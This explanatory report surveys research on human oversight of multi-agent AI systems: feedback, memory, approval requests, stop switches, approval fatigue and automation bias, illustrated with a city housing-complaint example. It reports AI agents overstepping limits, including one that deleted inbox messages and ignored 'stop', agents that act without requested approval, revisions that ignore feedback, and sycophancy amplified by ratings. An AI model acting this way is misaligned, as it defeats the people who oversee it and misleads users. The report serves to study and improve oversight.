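*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies the granularity of feedback using AMBIPOM, a prototype in which a person and an LLM plan work for several agents. The plan appears as a diagram, with a box for each step and arrows showing which steps need the results of others. Users can edit the diagram by hand, comment on the whole plan (global feedback), or comment only on selected steps (targeted feedback).

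Thirteen people at an industrial research laboratory repaired faulty plans with AMBIPOM and with a simpler version that lacked targeted feedback and the tools for merging and splitting steps. They reached the right answer in 63.5% of tasks with AMBIPOM and 71.2% with the simpler version. The difference of four tasks out of 52 is too small to show that the extra tools did harm, but the results don't suggest that they helped either. Participants needed slightly fewer rounds of revising and running the plan with AMBIPOM (3.4 against 3.6).

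In a larger test without the participants, He and colleagues damaged good plans in known ways to make 1,150 faulty ones, then gave the LLM a written instruction for each repair. For one group of tasks, multi-step arithmetic, they ran the repaired plans to check the answers. Global feedback led to the correct answer in 84.0% of cases and targeted feedback in 54.5%. The gap came mainly from repairs that changed how steps connected. When a step was missing, for example, global feedback succeeded in 86.0% of cases and targeted feedback in 12.8%.

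Targeted feedback left every step outside the selection unchanged, whereas global feedback altered up to 2.7% of the other steps, depending on the repair. Targeted feedback also did slightly better when only the wording of one step had to change (90% against 86%, a difference of two plans out of 50).

The gap comes partly from missing context, not only from how specific the comments were. With targeted feedback, the LLM normally saw only the selected steps and their connections to the rest of the plan. When He and colleagues also showed it the whole plan, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.7%. The caseworker should therefore be able to point at a single filing while the agents still see the full complaint and the list of themes.

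The correction "damp, not noise" suits targeted feedback because it changes only one label. A request to split "repairs" into two themes suits global feedback because it could affect hundreds of filings.

### Three routes from a comment to a change

A comment can change the text the agents work from, or it can change the model itself through supervised fine-tuning on edits or reinforcement learning on ratings.

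The quickest way to apply a person's feedback is to add it to the prompt, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. The comment takes effect at once but is lost when the session ends unless the system stores it. Zou and colleagues count this difficulty in accumulating lessons among the main weaknesses of prompting.

Storing the caseworker's words may not be enough, because the agents also have to apply them to the right cases. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) presents a memory that turns each correction into a rule and links it to the point in the work where it matters. In each of the 71 test scenarios, an agent receives corrections while working on one company and then has to apply them to another. The agent scored 95% with this memory and 55% when it retrieved passages from old sessions instead. However, every scenario began with an empty memory,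 so the test doesn't show how well the rules would work after years of corrections.

The system also records who made each correction. If two people disagree, it follows the current user's rule or, failing that, the majority's. If there is no majority, it applies neither rule. This works for personal preferences, such as how to format a table, but it would be a mistake for housing themes, because two caseworkers could get different counts from the same complaints. Someone at the city would have to settle the disagreement for everyone.

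The second route, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model further on examples of good output, which can come from people's edits. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that an edit can serve as training material in three ways. In what follows, x is the complaint, y is the agent's filing and y′ is the caseworker's edited version.

- As an example, the edit trains the model to produce y′ when it receives x. This works poorly if the person improved the output only partly.
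- As a preference, it trains the model to favour y′ over y, without assuming that y′ is ideal.
- As a cost, it trains the model to produce output that people edit less. The cost is c = Δ(y, y′), where Δ measures how much text the person changed.

Strictly, only the first use is supervised fine-tuning, and the third is a form of reinforcement learning. Misra and colleagues prove that the three have different strengths, depending on the users and the data. They also tested a method that trains several versions of the model and gradually favours the one needing the fewest edits. In experiments with simulated users, it did better than relying on any single kind of feedback.

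The cost measure has two weaknesses in the housing case. Replacing "noise" with "damp" changes one word, so it scores lower than tidying the style of a paragraph, even though it matters more to the tenant. An unedited output scores zero, so a caseworker who is too busy to correct a filing appears satisfied with it.

The third route is reinforcement learning on ratings, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. People compare pairs of outputs, and their choices train a second model, the reward model, to give each output a score r. In a common version, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

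P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability is one half when the scores are equal and rises as A's score increases relative to the other. The developer then trains the original model to produce high-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour. For the fan complaint, the caseworker would choose filing it under damp over filing it under noise, and the reward model would learn from that choice without receiving the reason for it.

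The routes also differ in how long the correction lasts and who can inspect it.

| Route | What the correction changes | How long it lasts | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | The text the model reads next | Until the session ends or the text drops out | Anyone who can open the conversation |
| Stored memory | A note or rule that the agents retrieve | Until someone edits or deletes it | Anyone who can open the memory |
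| Fine-tuning on edits | The model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | The training team can see the edit, but nobody can read its effect in the parameters |
| Reinforcement learning on ratings | The reward model, then the parameters | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | The training team can see the rating but not the reason for it |

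With only 1,000 complaints, the city should use a stored rule. Training would need more data and engineering, and the report would probably be finished before the new model was ready. A council member who asks why fan complaints count as damp can also read a written rule.

### CentaurTA Studio and the simulated reviewer

*CentaurTA Studio* (Wang, Huang and Dragut, 2026) uses the prompt route for thematic analysis, the sorting of texts into codes and broader themes. One agent codes ten sentences at a time, and another marks each code as acceptable or not. A language model simulating a reviewer then drafts feedback with reasons. A human expert revises and confirms the drafts, and the system condenses the confirmed feedback into written principles, which it adds to both agents' prompts. The system keeps each version of the prompts, and the expert can read and edit the principles.

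Wang and colleagues removed parts of this process in turn, using 12 reflective essays by Chinese students. A language model scored the codes against a list of criteria written by other experts.

| Source of feedback | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated reviewer and expert | 90% | 25 minutes |
| Expert only | 90% | 42 minutes |
| Simulated reviewer only | 85% | 7 minutes |
| None | 81% | 3 minutes |

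The drafts saved 17 minutes without lowering the score, and the expert's involvement raised it by five points. In another run, where the system did not learn principles from the feedback, the score was slightly higher, at 92%, but the work took 180 minutes. The principles therefore seem to spare the expert from repeating corrections more than they improve the codes. All these figures come from one small set of texts.

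The simulated reviewer also changes the expert's role from writing feedback to validating it. An expert who confirms drafts mainly judges faults that a model has already found, rather than looking for them, and seeing a plausible answer first creates a risk of automation bias. The longer paper on the system, *CentaurTA* (Wang, Huang and Dragut, 2026), explains that the drafts also determine which items most need the expert's attention. If the simulated reviewer misses an error, the expert may never look at it.

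The comparison measured scores and time, which can't show how carefully the expert read the drafts. Researchers could check this by having the expert judge a random sample of codes before seeing any drafts, then comparing those judgments with the ones the expert later confirmed.

More feedback did not always improve the coding. Agreement between the marking agent and the human reviewers kept rising and passed 90% after about 20 rounds, but scores against the independent criteria peaked at about ten rounds and then fell because the principles had become too specialised to the passage under review. A team that tracked only agreement would have missed this decline and continued.

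### Measuring whether corrections persist

If corrections carry over from one session to the next, people should have to make fewer of them. *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent* (Li and Nakahara, 2026) measures this using only a log of what the person and the agent did. An agent proposes charts of sensor data from a semiconductor factory, and an analyst accepts, rejects or modifies them. The paper counts how many times the analyst intervenes before the charts reach a fixed standard, and compares that count between sessions.

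When the agent kept the analyst's earlier judgments, the average number of interventions fell from 2.18 in the first session to 0.70 in the fifth. When it didn't, the average rose from 1.95 to 2.47. The second condition is essential because each session used a different part of the data, so the fall alone could have meant that the later parts were easier.

The analyst was a computer simulation. Li and Nakahara controlled its behaviour to check that the measure responds when retention changes. They say the measure's usefulness with real analysts is untested.

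Real analysts may also make fewer corrections because they have stopped checking. AMBIPOM's participants often checked intermediate results early in the study but accepted plausible ones later, as they grew tired. A log could show the same decline in corrections whether the caseworker is tired or the agent is well trained. Li and Nakahara separately measure how often the analyst accepts bad proposals, which could distinguish the two cases, but this requires knowing which proposals are bad. The city could find out by having a second person file a random sample of complaints without seeing the agents' choices.

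### How feedback fails

Agents may ignore feedback even when it is clear. Yen and colleagues used a language model to label 842 revisions and found that 22% addressed none of the feedback, 34% some of it and 44% all of it. In one task, an assistant was supposed to decline off-topic questions but answered one about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback identified the mistake, yet every revision kept the answer and recommended a different kind of painting work.

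A fault that remains in the revised version is a sign that feedback was ignored. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes a simple check in which annotators compare the feedback with the revision and answer yes or no: did the revision resolve it? Someone should also check the rest of the output, because some of the revisions that Yen and colleagues studied fixed everything in the feedback but broke something that had been right.

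In other cases the agents apply a correction once and then lose it. This shows when the caseworker has to make the same correction again in a later session. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 programming tasks based on real user corrections. Agents with a standard memory tool violated 57.5% of the preferences that applied. With all the rules in the prompt, agents still violated 45.0%. The lowest rate, 29.9%, came from stating when each rule applied and checking the agent's work against it. For the fan complaint, a check could flag any complaint filed under noise that mentions wet walls or mould.

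Feedback can also be too coarse for the agents to locate the error. One sign is that successive versions change in different places while the error remains. A colleague can test the feedback by reading it beside the output and marking what needs to change. If the colleague can't tell what to mark, the agents will probably struggle too.

The remaining failure is a bias towards pleasing answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a false belief that the user's prompt reveals. User ratings can encourage this bias. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in commercial use, found that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often gave none to an early clarifying question. A model trained directly on those ratings could learn to flatter people and stop asking for missing facts, so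 the developers used the ratings only as an additional score for ranking outputs.

Human preferences only partly explain why models tend to agree with users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between responses. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points in two of the collections but only 1.5 points in the third. This preference was often strongest where agreement was justified, for instance because the user was right.

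They found that personal information had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. This is a reason for the city to store a rule about damp complaints rather than a description of the caseworker's opinions.

A sign of this bias is that ratings rise while accuracy on an independently checked sample does not. The city can also test for it by giving the agents a few wrong corrections, such as "this is about damp" for a complaint that mentions only traffic, and seeing whether they object.

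If an agent saves a wrong correction, retracting it in conversation may not be enough. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that correcting the stored notes worked better. For one agent, two rounds of editing the notes cut later failures from 35.3% to 29.9%, although about three quarters of the saved claims remained. People who give feedback through memory therefore need to be able to open the notes and check that a withdrawn correction is gone.

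### Influence without a veto

Even when none of this goes wrong, the caseworker can influence the agents but cannot veto what they do. After the caseworker comments "damp, not noise", the agents may refile the complaint correctly or leave it where it is, and the report can go to the council either way. That is why feedback was no substitute for control in HAS-Bench's authorisation tasks.

Giving feedback is therefore a weak way to oversee any single result. Good feedback may raise the average quality of the filings over several months, or lower it if given carelessly, but it does little for the tenant whose complaint the agents misfiled today.

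## Setting up a person as a control point

An officer can keep a wrong record out of the database only if the records software waits for the officer's answer or lets the officer halt the agents. Most agent products already include similar controls. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 systems in production use and found that 15 asked for approval during the work, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let users write rules.

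### Six forms of control

Suppose the agents want to mark a broken boiler in one flat as repaired. The officer could control that change in six ways.

| Form | What the officer sees | What happens in the meantime | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of an action | A request to change this record to "done" | The record stays as it is; the agents may work on other complaints | Blocks this change |
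| Approval of a plan | A list of steps, before the work starts | Nothing has happened yet | Sends the plan back or ends the task |
| Standing rule | The rule itself, and later any case it refers back | "Allow" and "never" cause no wait; "ask" produces an approval request | "Never" blocks every matching change without asking |
| Interruption | The work in progress | The agents keep working until the officer steps in | Changes the instructions for the remaining work |
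| Takeover | The record and the agents' work so far | The agents pause while the officer works | The officer makes a different change, or none |
| Stop switch | An activity log or an alarm | The agents keep acting until someone presses it | Ends all the work, harmless work included |

Approval of an action or a plan is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, while interruption and the stop switch are switches. The designer of a gate must also decide what happens when nobody responds. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a file system for coding agents that refuses any request that nobody answers in time. That suits the boiler record, because a complaint that stays open overnight does little damage. It would suit an urgent warning to a tenant less well, so the default should depend on whether acting or waiting would do more harm.

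A refusal can also be ambiguous. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. The researchers recommend separate controls for refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For the boiler, "no" could mean "wait for the contractor's confirmation" or "never close heating complaints yourselves", and the officer's screen should offer both.

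The designer also has to decide how many refusals to allow before a person takes over the decision. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a mode in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when that model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person. If no person is present, the program ends.

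Approving a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and people seem to consider it more carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The difference in attention may be smaller than these figures suggest, since most individual requests are harmless and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. A plan also leaves many details open. "Close the complaints where the repair is complete" is a sensible step, but the officer can't tell from it which boilers the agents will count as repaired.

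Checkpoints during the task would let the officer see some of those cases. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes confirmation at the end as the dominant practice and compares checkpoints with it. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants preferred checkpoints because one early error can spoil everything after it and force a restart.

Interrupting the agents helps only if they can change course. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks and added to, revised or withdrew the instructions partway through. The agents often continued with outdated assumptions or gave answers that didn't fit the new goal. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) likewise found that models that do well on uninterrupted tasks may do badly after an interruption. Newer models may handle interruptions better, but the city should test this separately from ordinary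 accuracy. If the officer explains halfway through that "visited" in the contractor's file doesn't mean "repaired", the agents must also recheck the records they have already changed.

Takeover suits actions too sensitive to delegate. One practitioner preferred to delete files personally, even when the agent had a good reason to delete them. Handing the work back carries the same risk as an interruption, because the agents may continue from an outdated understanding of the record.

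A stop switch has to work whether or not the agent cooperates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The agent has to interpret a typed "stop" like any other message, so the city's switch should cut off the agents' access to the records and the email system.

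Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Zhong and colleagues therefore hold all of an agent's file changes in a temporary area until the user commits or discards them. The city could hold changes to its records the same way, but not replies, because nobody can unsend them.

### What an approval request has to show

Zhong and colleagues built their system after studying 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or seemed able to do so. User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the users' settings approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effects. A few reports involved both problems.

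In most of the 105 cases, nobody was reading the approval requests. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the burden of answering hundreds of them per session. Their study can't show how often approval works, because a user who refuses a bad deletion has little reason to report it. User review was the least common of the three causes they counted. The model contributed to 168 reports and the software around it to 218, and some reports had more than one cause.

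In the housing system, a request might read "Run monthly_update on 14 records". That is accurate, but the officer couldn't tell from it that the update would close four heating complaints. In YoloFS, requests name the file that the agent wants to reach instead of the command. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. A script gave the answers, so the test shows that people would have fewer questions to answer, but it doesn't show that they would answer them better.

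Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how people answer an agent's requests to take actions that look harmless alone. In their main example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices several steps earlier.

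Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions with one of four screens. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
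| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the estimated effect on unsafe approvals ranges from a reduction of 19.7 percentage points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the log and the same number with the consequence screen.

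The consequence screen follows four principles that the city could copy. It quotes the user's original restriction, names the exact action and recipient, states the combined effect in one sentence, and links that sentence to the events behind it. For the boiler, the request might read, "This will close the complaint. The contractor recorded a visit on Tuesday. There is no confirmation that the heating works." The facts must come from the system's own records, because an agent that wrongly treats the repair as finished will describe it as finished. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could itself produce automation bias, so the statement should also show what information is missing.

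Better information also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. Those with the consequence screen refused about 14% of them, compared with 8% for those who saw only a description. In an office where nearly all requests are legitimate, these refusals could far outnumber the harmful actions the officer stops.

### How people answer requests at work

People who get permission requests all day have less patience for them than volunteers with 12 decisions to make. After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, who could choose several answers, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeated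 the purpose of a faster tool.

Of the respondents, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than other requests, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Most (69.2%) also said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents during the work. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and they probably overstated how careful they were. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but a much smaller share said they read the requests carefully.

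The practitioners also cared whether they could undo an action, and Salerno and colleagues suggest stating in each request whether that is possible. The city's software could show "You can reopen this complaint" beside a record change and "You can't recall this message" beside a reply. The officer would then know which actions need only a quick look.

### Rules written in advance

With a standing rule, a person can make the decision in advance, at a calmer moment. The officer could write "never promise a repair date" once instead of checking every draft for such promises. Yan tested whether rules like this protect people better than separate approvals do.

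The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

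The group with rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, about 40%, compared with 59.6% for separate approvals and 53.9% for automated review. After adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points against separate approvals and 14.5 against automated review, but only the first remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests per person from 18 to 10.9, but the estimate of total time saved, including the time spent writing rules, was too uncertain to show a clear saving.

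Participants mostly chose rules that postponed the decision. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". When excessive actions then required approval, participants approved 133 of 199. Only 15 excessive actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked every excessive action and no necessary one, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

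It isn't clear why the rules group approved so much. People who wrote "never" rules no longer saw the requests those rules blocked, so the people who still saw such requests may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't explain the overall result, because the total includes the blocked actions. People may have trusted a request more because it had come through their own rules, but the experiment didn't test this. It was also a simulation, with nobody's own money or messages at risk. Yan recruited some of the rules group later than the others, although the first participants alone showed a similar gap.

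The result is stronger evidence against vague rules than against rules in general. Before choosing "ask", the officer should see how many requests it would have produced last month, with a few examples, much as Yan proposes. A narrower rule may then make most of those requests unnecessary. For instance, it could let the agents close a complaint without asking if both the contractor and the tenant have confirmed the repair, but forbid them to close a heating complaint without the tenant's confirmation.

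The software must also apply the rules as written. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes acted without asking, for example to create an email draft. They also found no way within the Claude Cowork app to withdraw an old session's access to a folder. Such products change quickly, but the city can test them itself. It can set a rule, have the agents attempt a harmless action, and see whether the approval request appears. It can then withdraw a permission and try again.

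### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is often invisible from outside. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how people who receive repeated requests scrutinize them less and less until they review them by reflex, and notes that this can go on for a long time before any failure reveals it. Adding agents makes the problem worse because each one sends requests to the same few people.

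High approval rates may be a sign of reviewer fatigue, but they don't prove it. Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests in Anthropic's earlier report and 97% in the later one. But if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. A test of reviewers' attention has to include requests they should refuse.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one request on screen with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

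Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product with the automated reviewer. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people with more to lose might do better. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But testers who had answered few requests already missed about five of every six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests with the barest screen, perhaps because half of the requests they saw were unsafe, while people who almost never see an unsafe request may stop looking for one.

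Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asks what fatigue implies for the number of requests. This work is a model, not a study of people. It gives a reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests the following chance of catching a dangerous one:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer's catch rate is 100% for the first 25 requests, then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. Turan applied this rule to 125 coding-agent actions that a language model had scored for risk, and varied how many went to the reviewer.

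| Capacity | Best share of actions to show | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, showing the reviewer every action is less safe than showing a selection. Turan acknowledges that this follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The model's reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers after a break, and 83 of the 125 actions count as dangerous, a far higher share than there would be in an office. The percentages therefore don't apply to the city.

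In Yan's study, the group that saw every action also blocked the most, but participants had only 18 requests each, which could be within most people's capacity. This result is consistent with the model if extra requests help up to some point and harm after it. Nobody has yet measured where that point is.

### When fewer requests catch more

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the housing agents propose 200 actions, of which 10 are harmful. If the officer reviews all 200, loses attention and catches only 30% of the harmful ones, that makes 3. If software instead selects 40 actions for review, including 8 of the harmful ones, and the officer catches 80% of those, that makes 6.4 on average.

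In general,

harmful actions caught = H × s × c(n)

where H is the number of harmful actions, s is the share of them that the selection includes, and c(n) is the officer's catch rate when handling n requests. If the officer sees all N actions, s is 1 and the result is H × c(N). Showing a selection is better when

s > c(N) / c(n)

Here the right-hand side is 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375, so the selection must include at least 4 of the 10 harmful actions.

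The result reverses if the selection is poor. With only 3 harmful actions among the 40, the officer would catch 2.4 on average, fewer than by looking at everything. A random selection would contain about 2, of which the officer would catch 1.6. The result also reverses if the officer doesn't tire much. Reviewing all 200 is better if the officer catches more than 64% of the harmful actions that way, since the selection leads to a catch rate of 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

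Saving the officer's time can be another reason to send them only some of the requests. At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' study, 200 bare descriptions would take about 54 minutes, while 40 requests with the consequence screen would take about 22. The city could therefore give the officer better evidence while taking up less of their time.

The formula has a serious weakness because it counts every harmful action equally. Two of the ten never reach the officer, and if one of them closes a complaint from a tenant without heating, catching several misworded replies doesn't make up for it. Actions that could do that much damage should always go to the officer, even when the software rates an error as very unlikely. The city must also check some of the 160 actions the officer doesn't see, because otherwise it can't estimate s.

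In Anthropic's figures, people catch 17% of harmful actions early in a session and 5% late in one. The late rate is about 0.29 times the early rate, so people who saw only a third of the dangerous commands but stayed at the early rate would catch more than people who saw all of them at the late rate. But even at 17%, they would stop only about 1.4 of 8 harmful actions. Reducing the number of requests won't make a control point effective if people can't recognise a harmful request when they are fresh.

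This is the argument for letting software refuse some actions itself instead of only choosing what a person sees. Anthropic has made automated review the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An earlier version of the automated reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. An officer could also be wrong about whether a tenant had consented, but can telephone the tenant to check.

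### What an approval shows about the approver

A recorded approval shows that someone with the right access allowed an action at a certain time. If the software ties the approval to the exact action and asks again when the details change, the record also shows which action the person allowed. A council investigating a wrong record can use this information even before considering whether the approving officer was to blame or had a legal duty to step in.

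A logged approval is poor evidence that the person understood the action. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people using the most minimal screen approved more than half of the unsafe requests, and a log would record those approvals the same way as sound ones. The agent may also do something other than what the approver expected, as happened to one practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed.

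A long series of approvals doesn't help much either. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating it as a stable preference, because it may come from habit or a deadline. A system that learned from the officer's last 50 clicks could make a permanent rule out of approvals given while tired. The approver's sense of control isn't a better guide, since Yan's participants reported similarly high control in all three groups, including the one that blocked the least.

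If the officer refuses to close the boiler complaint and writes "visit recorded, heating not confirmed", the officer has evidently looked at the evidence, which a click alone would not show. For the few changes that could leave a tenant without heating, the software could also require the officer to select the document that confirms the repair before approving. No experiment here has tested that step, and people could learn to select a document without reading it, but a colleague could at least check the choice.

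## Setting up a person as a validator of finished work

Even if an officer answers every approval request correctly, the housing report can still misrepresent what tenants wrote. The analyst who validates the report is responsible for catching such errors. The analyst can take longer than the officer because the report isn't released until the analyst accepts it. However, the analyst may agree with the report simply because it reads well.

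This is automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the mistakes it causes into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. An analyst who accepts the label "noise" for a damp complaint because the agents chose it makes an error of commission. Failing to notice that the agents left 30 complaints out of the report is an error of omission.

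*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained the bias as a problem of attention. People skip their own check most often when they have a lot else to think about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so how a city sets up the review can affect it.

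### Five steps

| Step | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the standard before anyone sees the result | Lowering the bar to fit what the agents produced | Some hours of writing, and revisions when real cases don't fit |
| Have the validator judge before seeing the agents' answer | Agreement that only echoes the agents | Doing part of the work twice |
| Choose full review or a sample | Hurried reading of everything, or no reading where errors do most harm | Hours of reading for a full review; uncorrected errors outside a sample |
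| Supply evidence the validator can check | Acceptance because an explanation sounds reasonable | Building links from each claim to its source |
| Give the validator real power to reject | A sign-off that can't change anything | Delay, and second looks at work that was right |

The evidence for these steps comes from separate studies of quite different tasks, so how much they achieve together is unknown.

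### The standard and the first judgment

For the housing report, the standard might require every quotation to match a complaint word for word, the counts to match a recount, and no more than 2% of the labels to be wrong. It also has to define a wrong label, for instance whether a complaint about a noisy fan in a damp bathroom belongs under noise.

A list of likely errors is a good place to start. For *ISTQB Certifications Under the Lens* (2026), a review of certificates for software testers, the researchers listed the errors they expected before using an AI agent, including invented sources, wrong percentages and quotations without a link to the original. They also planned checks, such as comparing the agent's paraphrases with the source texts. No list will cover every case, so when the analyst meets a new borderline complaint halfway through, the fair course is to write down the new rule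 and apply it to the labels already checked.

The case for having people judge before they see a model's suggestions rests largely on an experiment with material much like the city's. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports on 410 people who labeled quotations from community conversations in New York and Boston by theme. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. For the New York conversations, the labels chosen by a majority of unaided people overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. Among people who saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the overlap was between 81% and 87%.

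The suggestions didn't save time either. People took an average of 54 seconds per quotation without GPT-4's suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although those with suggestions also had to rate them. People with suggestions felt more confident. The participants were crowdworkers without special knowledge of the communities, and experts might be less swayed by the suggestions. Still, if an analyst reviews the agents' labels and agrees with 85% of them, that doesn't show that 85% of the labels are correct.

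*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a stronger version of this step. It cites an experiment with 199 people in which measures that force deliberate thought, such as answering before seeing the AI's answer, reduced overreliance where explanations had not. The measures didn't eliminate overreliance, and participants liked the most effective ones least. A city that chose its review screen by staff satisfaction would probably drop this step.

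The analyst only needs to label a random 100 of the 1,000 complaints unaided, which would take an hour and a half at 54 seconds each. That is enough to reveal large disagreements, and it keeps the analyst in practice at a skill that may fade with long use of the system.

### Everything or a sample

Full review makes sense where a single error can do serious harm, so the city might check every label on a heating complaint. For the rest, a random sample can show whether the batch is good enough. If 5% of labels are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about ten wrong ones, and correcting only those leaves the other errors in the report. The standard should therefore include a rule for failed samples, such as sending the whole batch back.

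Reviewing only the labels that software marks as doubtful misses any errors the software fails to flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment checks in a US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged every error it could in principle detect, 21 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 27 reached it by adding ordinary review of unflagged ones. When the AI flagged only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. Ordinary review made the result less dependent on the AI's ability to find errors. The city could get some of the same protection by including unflagged labels in its sample.

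### Evidence and the power to reject

Jarmak distinguishes explanations, which describe why a result might be right, from checkable evidence, which gives the reviewer a practical way to find out if it is wrong. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. To check a claim in the report that 140 tenants complained about damp, the analyst needs a link to each complaint with the relevant sentence marked. A paragraph on how the agents interpret "damp" would add reading without letting the analyst test the claim.

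Jarmak recommends ending the review with a question that requires evidence, since anyone can answer "Have you reviewed this?" by ticking a box. For a theme, the question might be "Which complaint fits this theme least well?"

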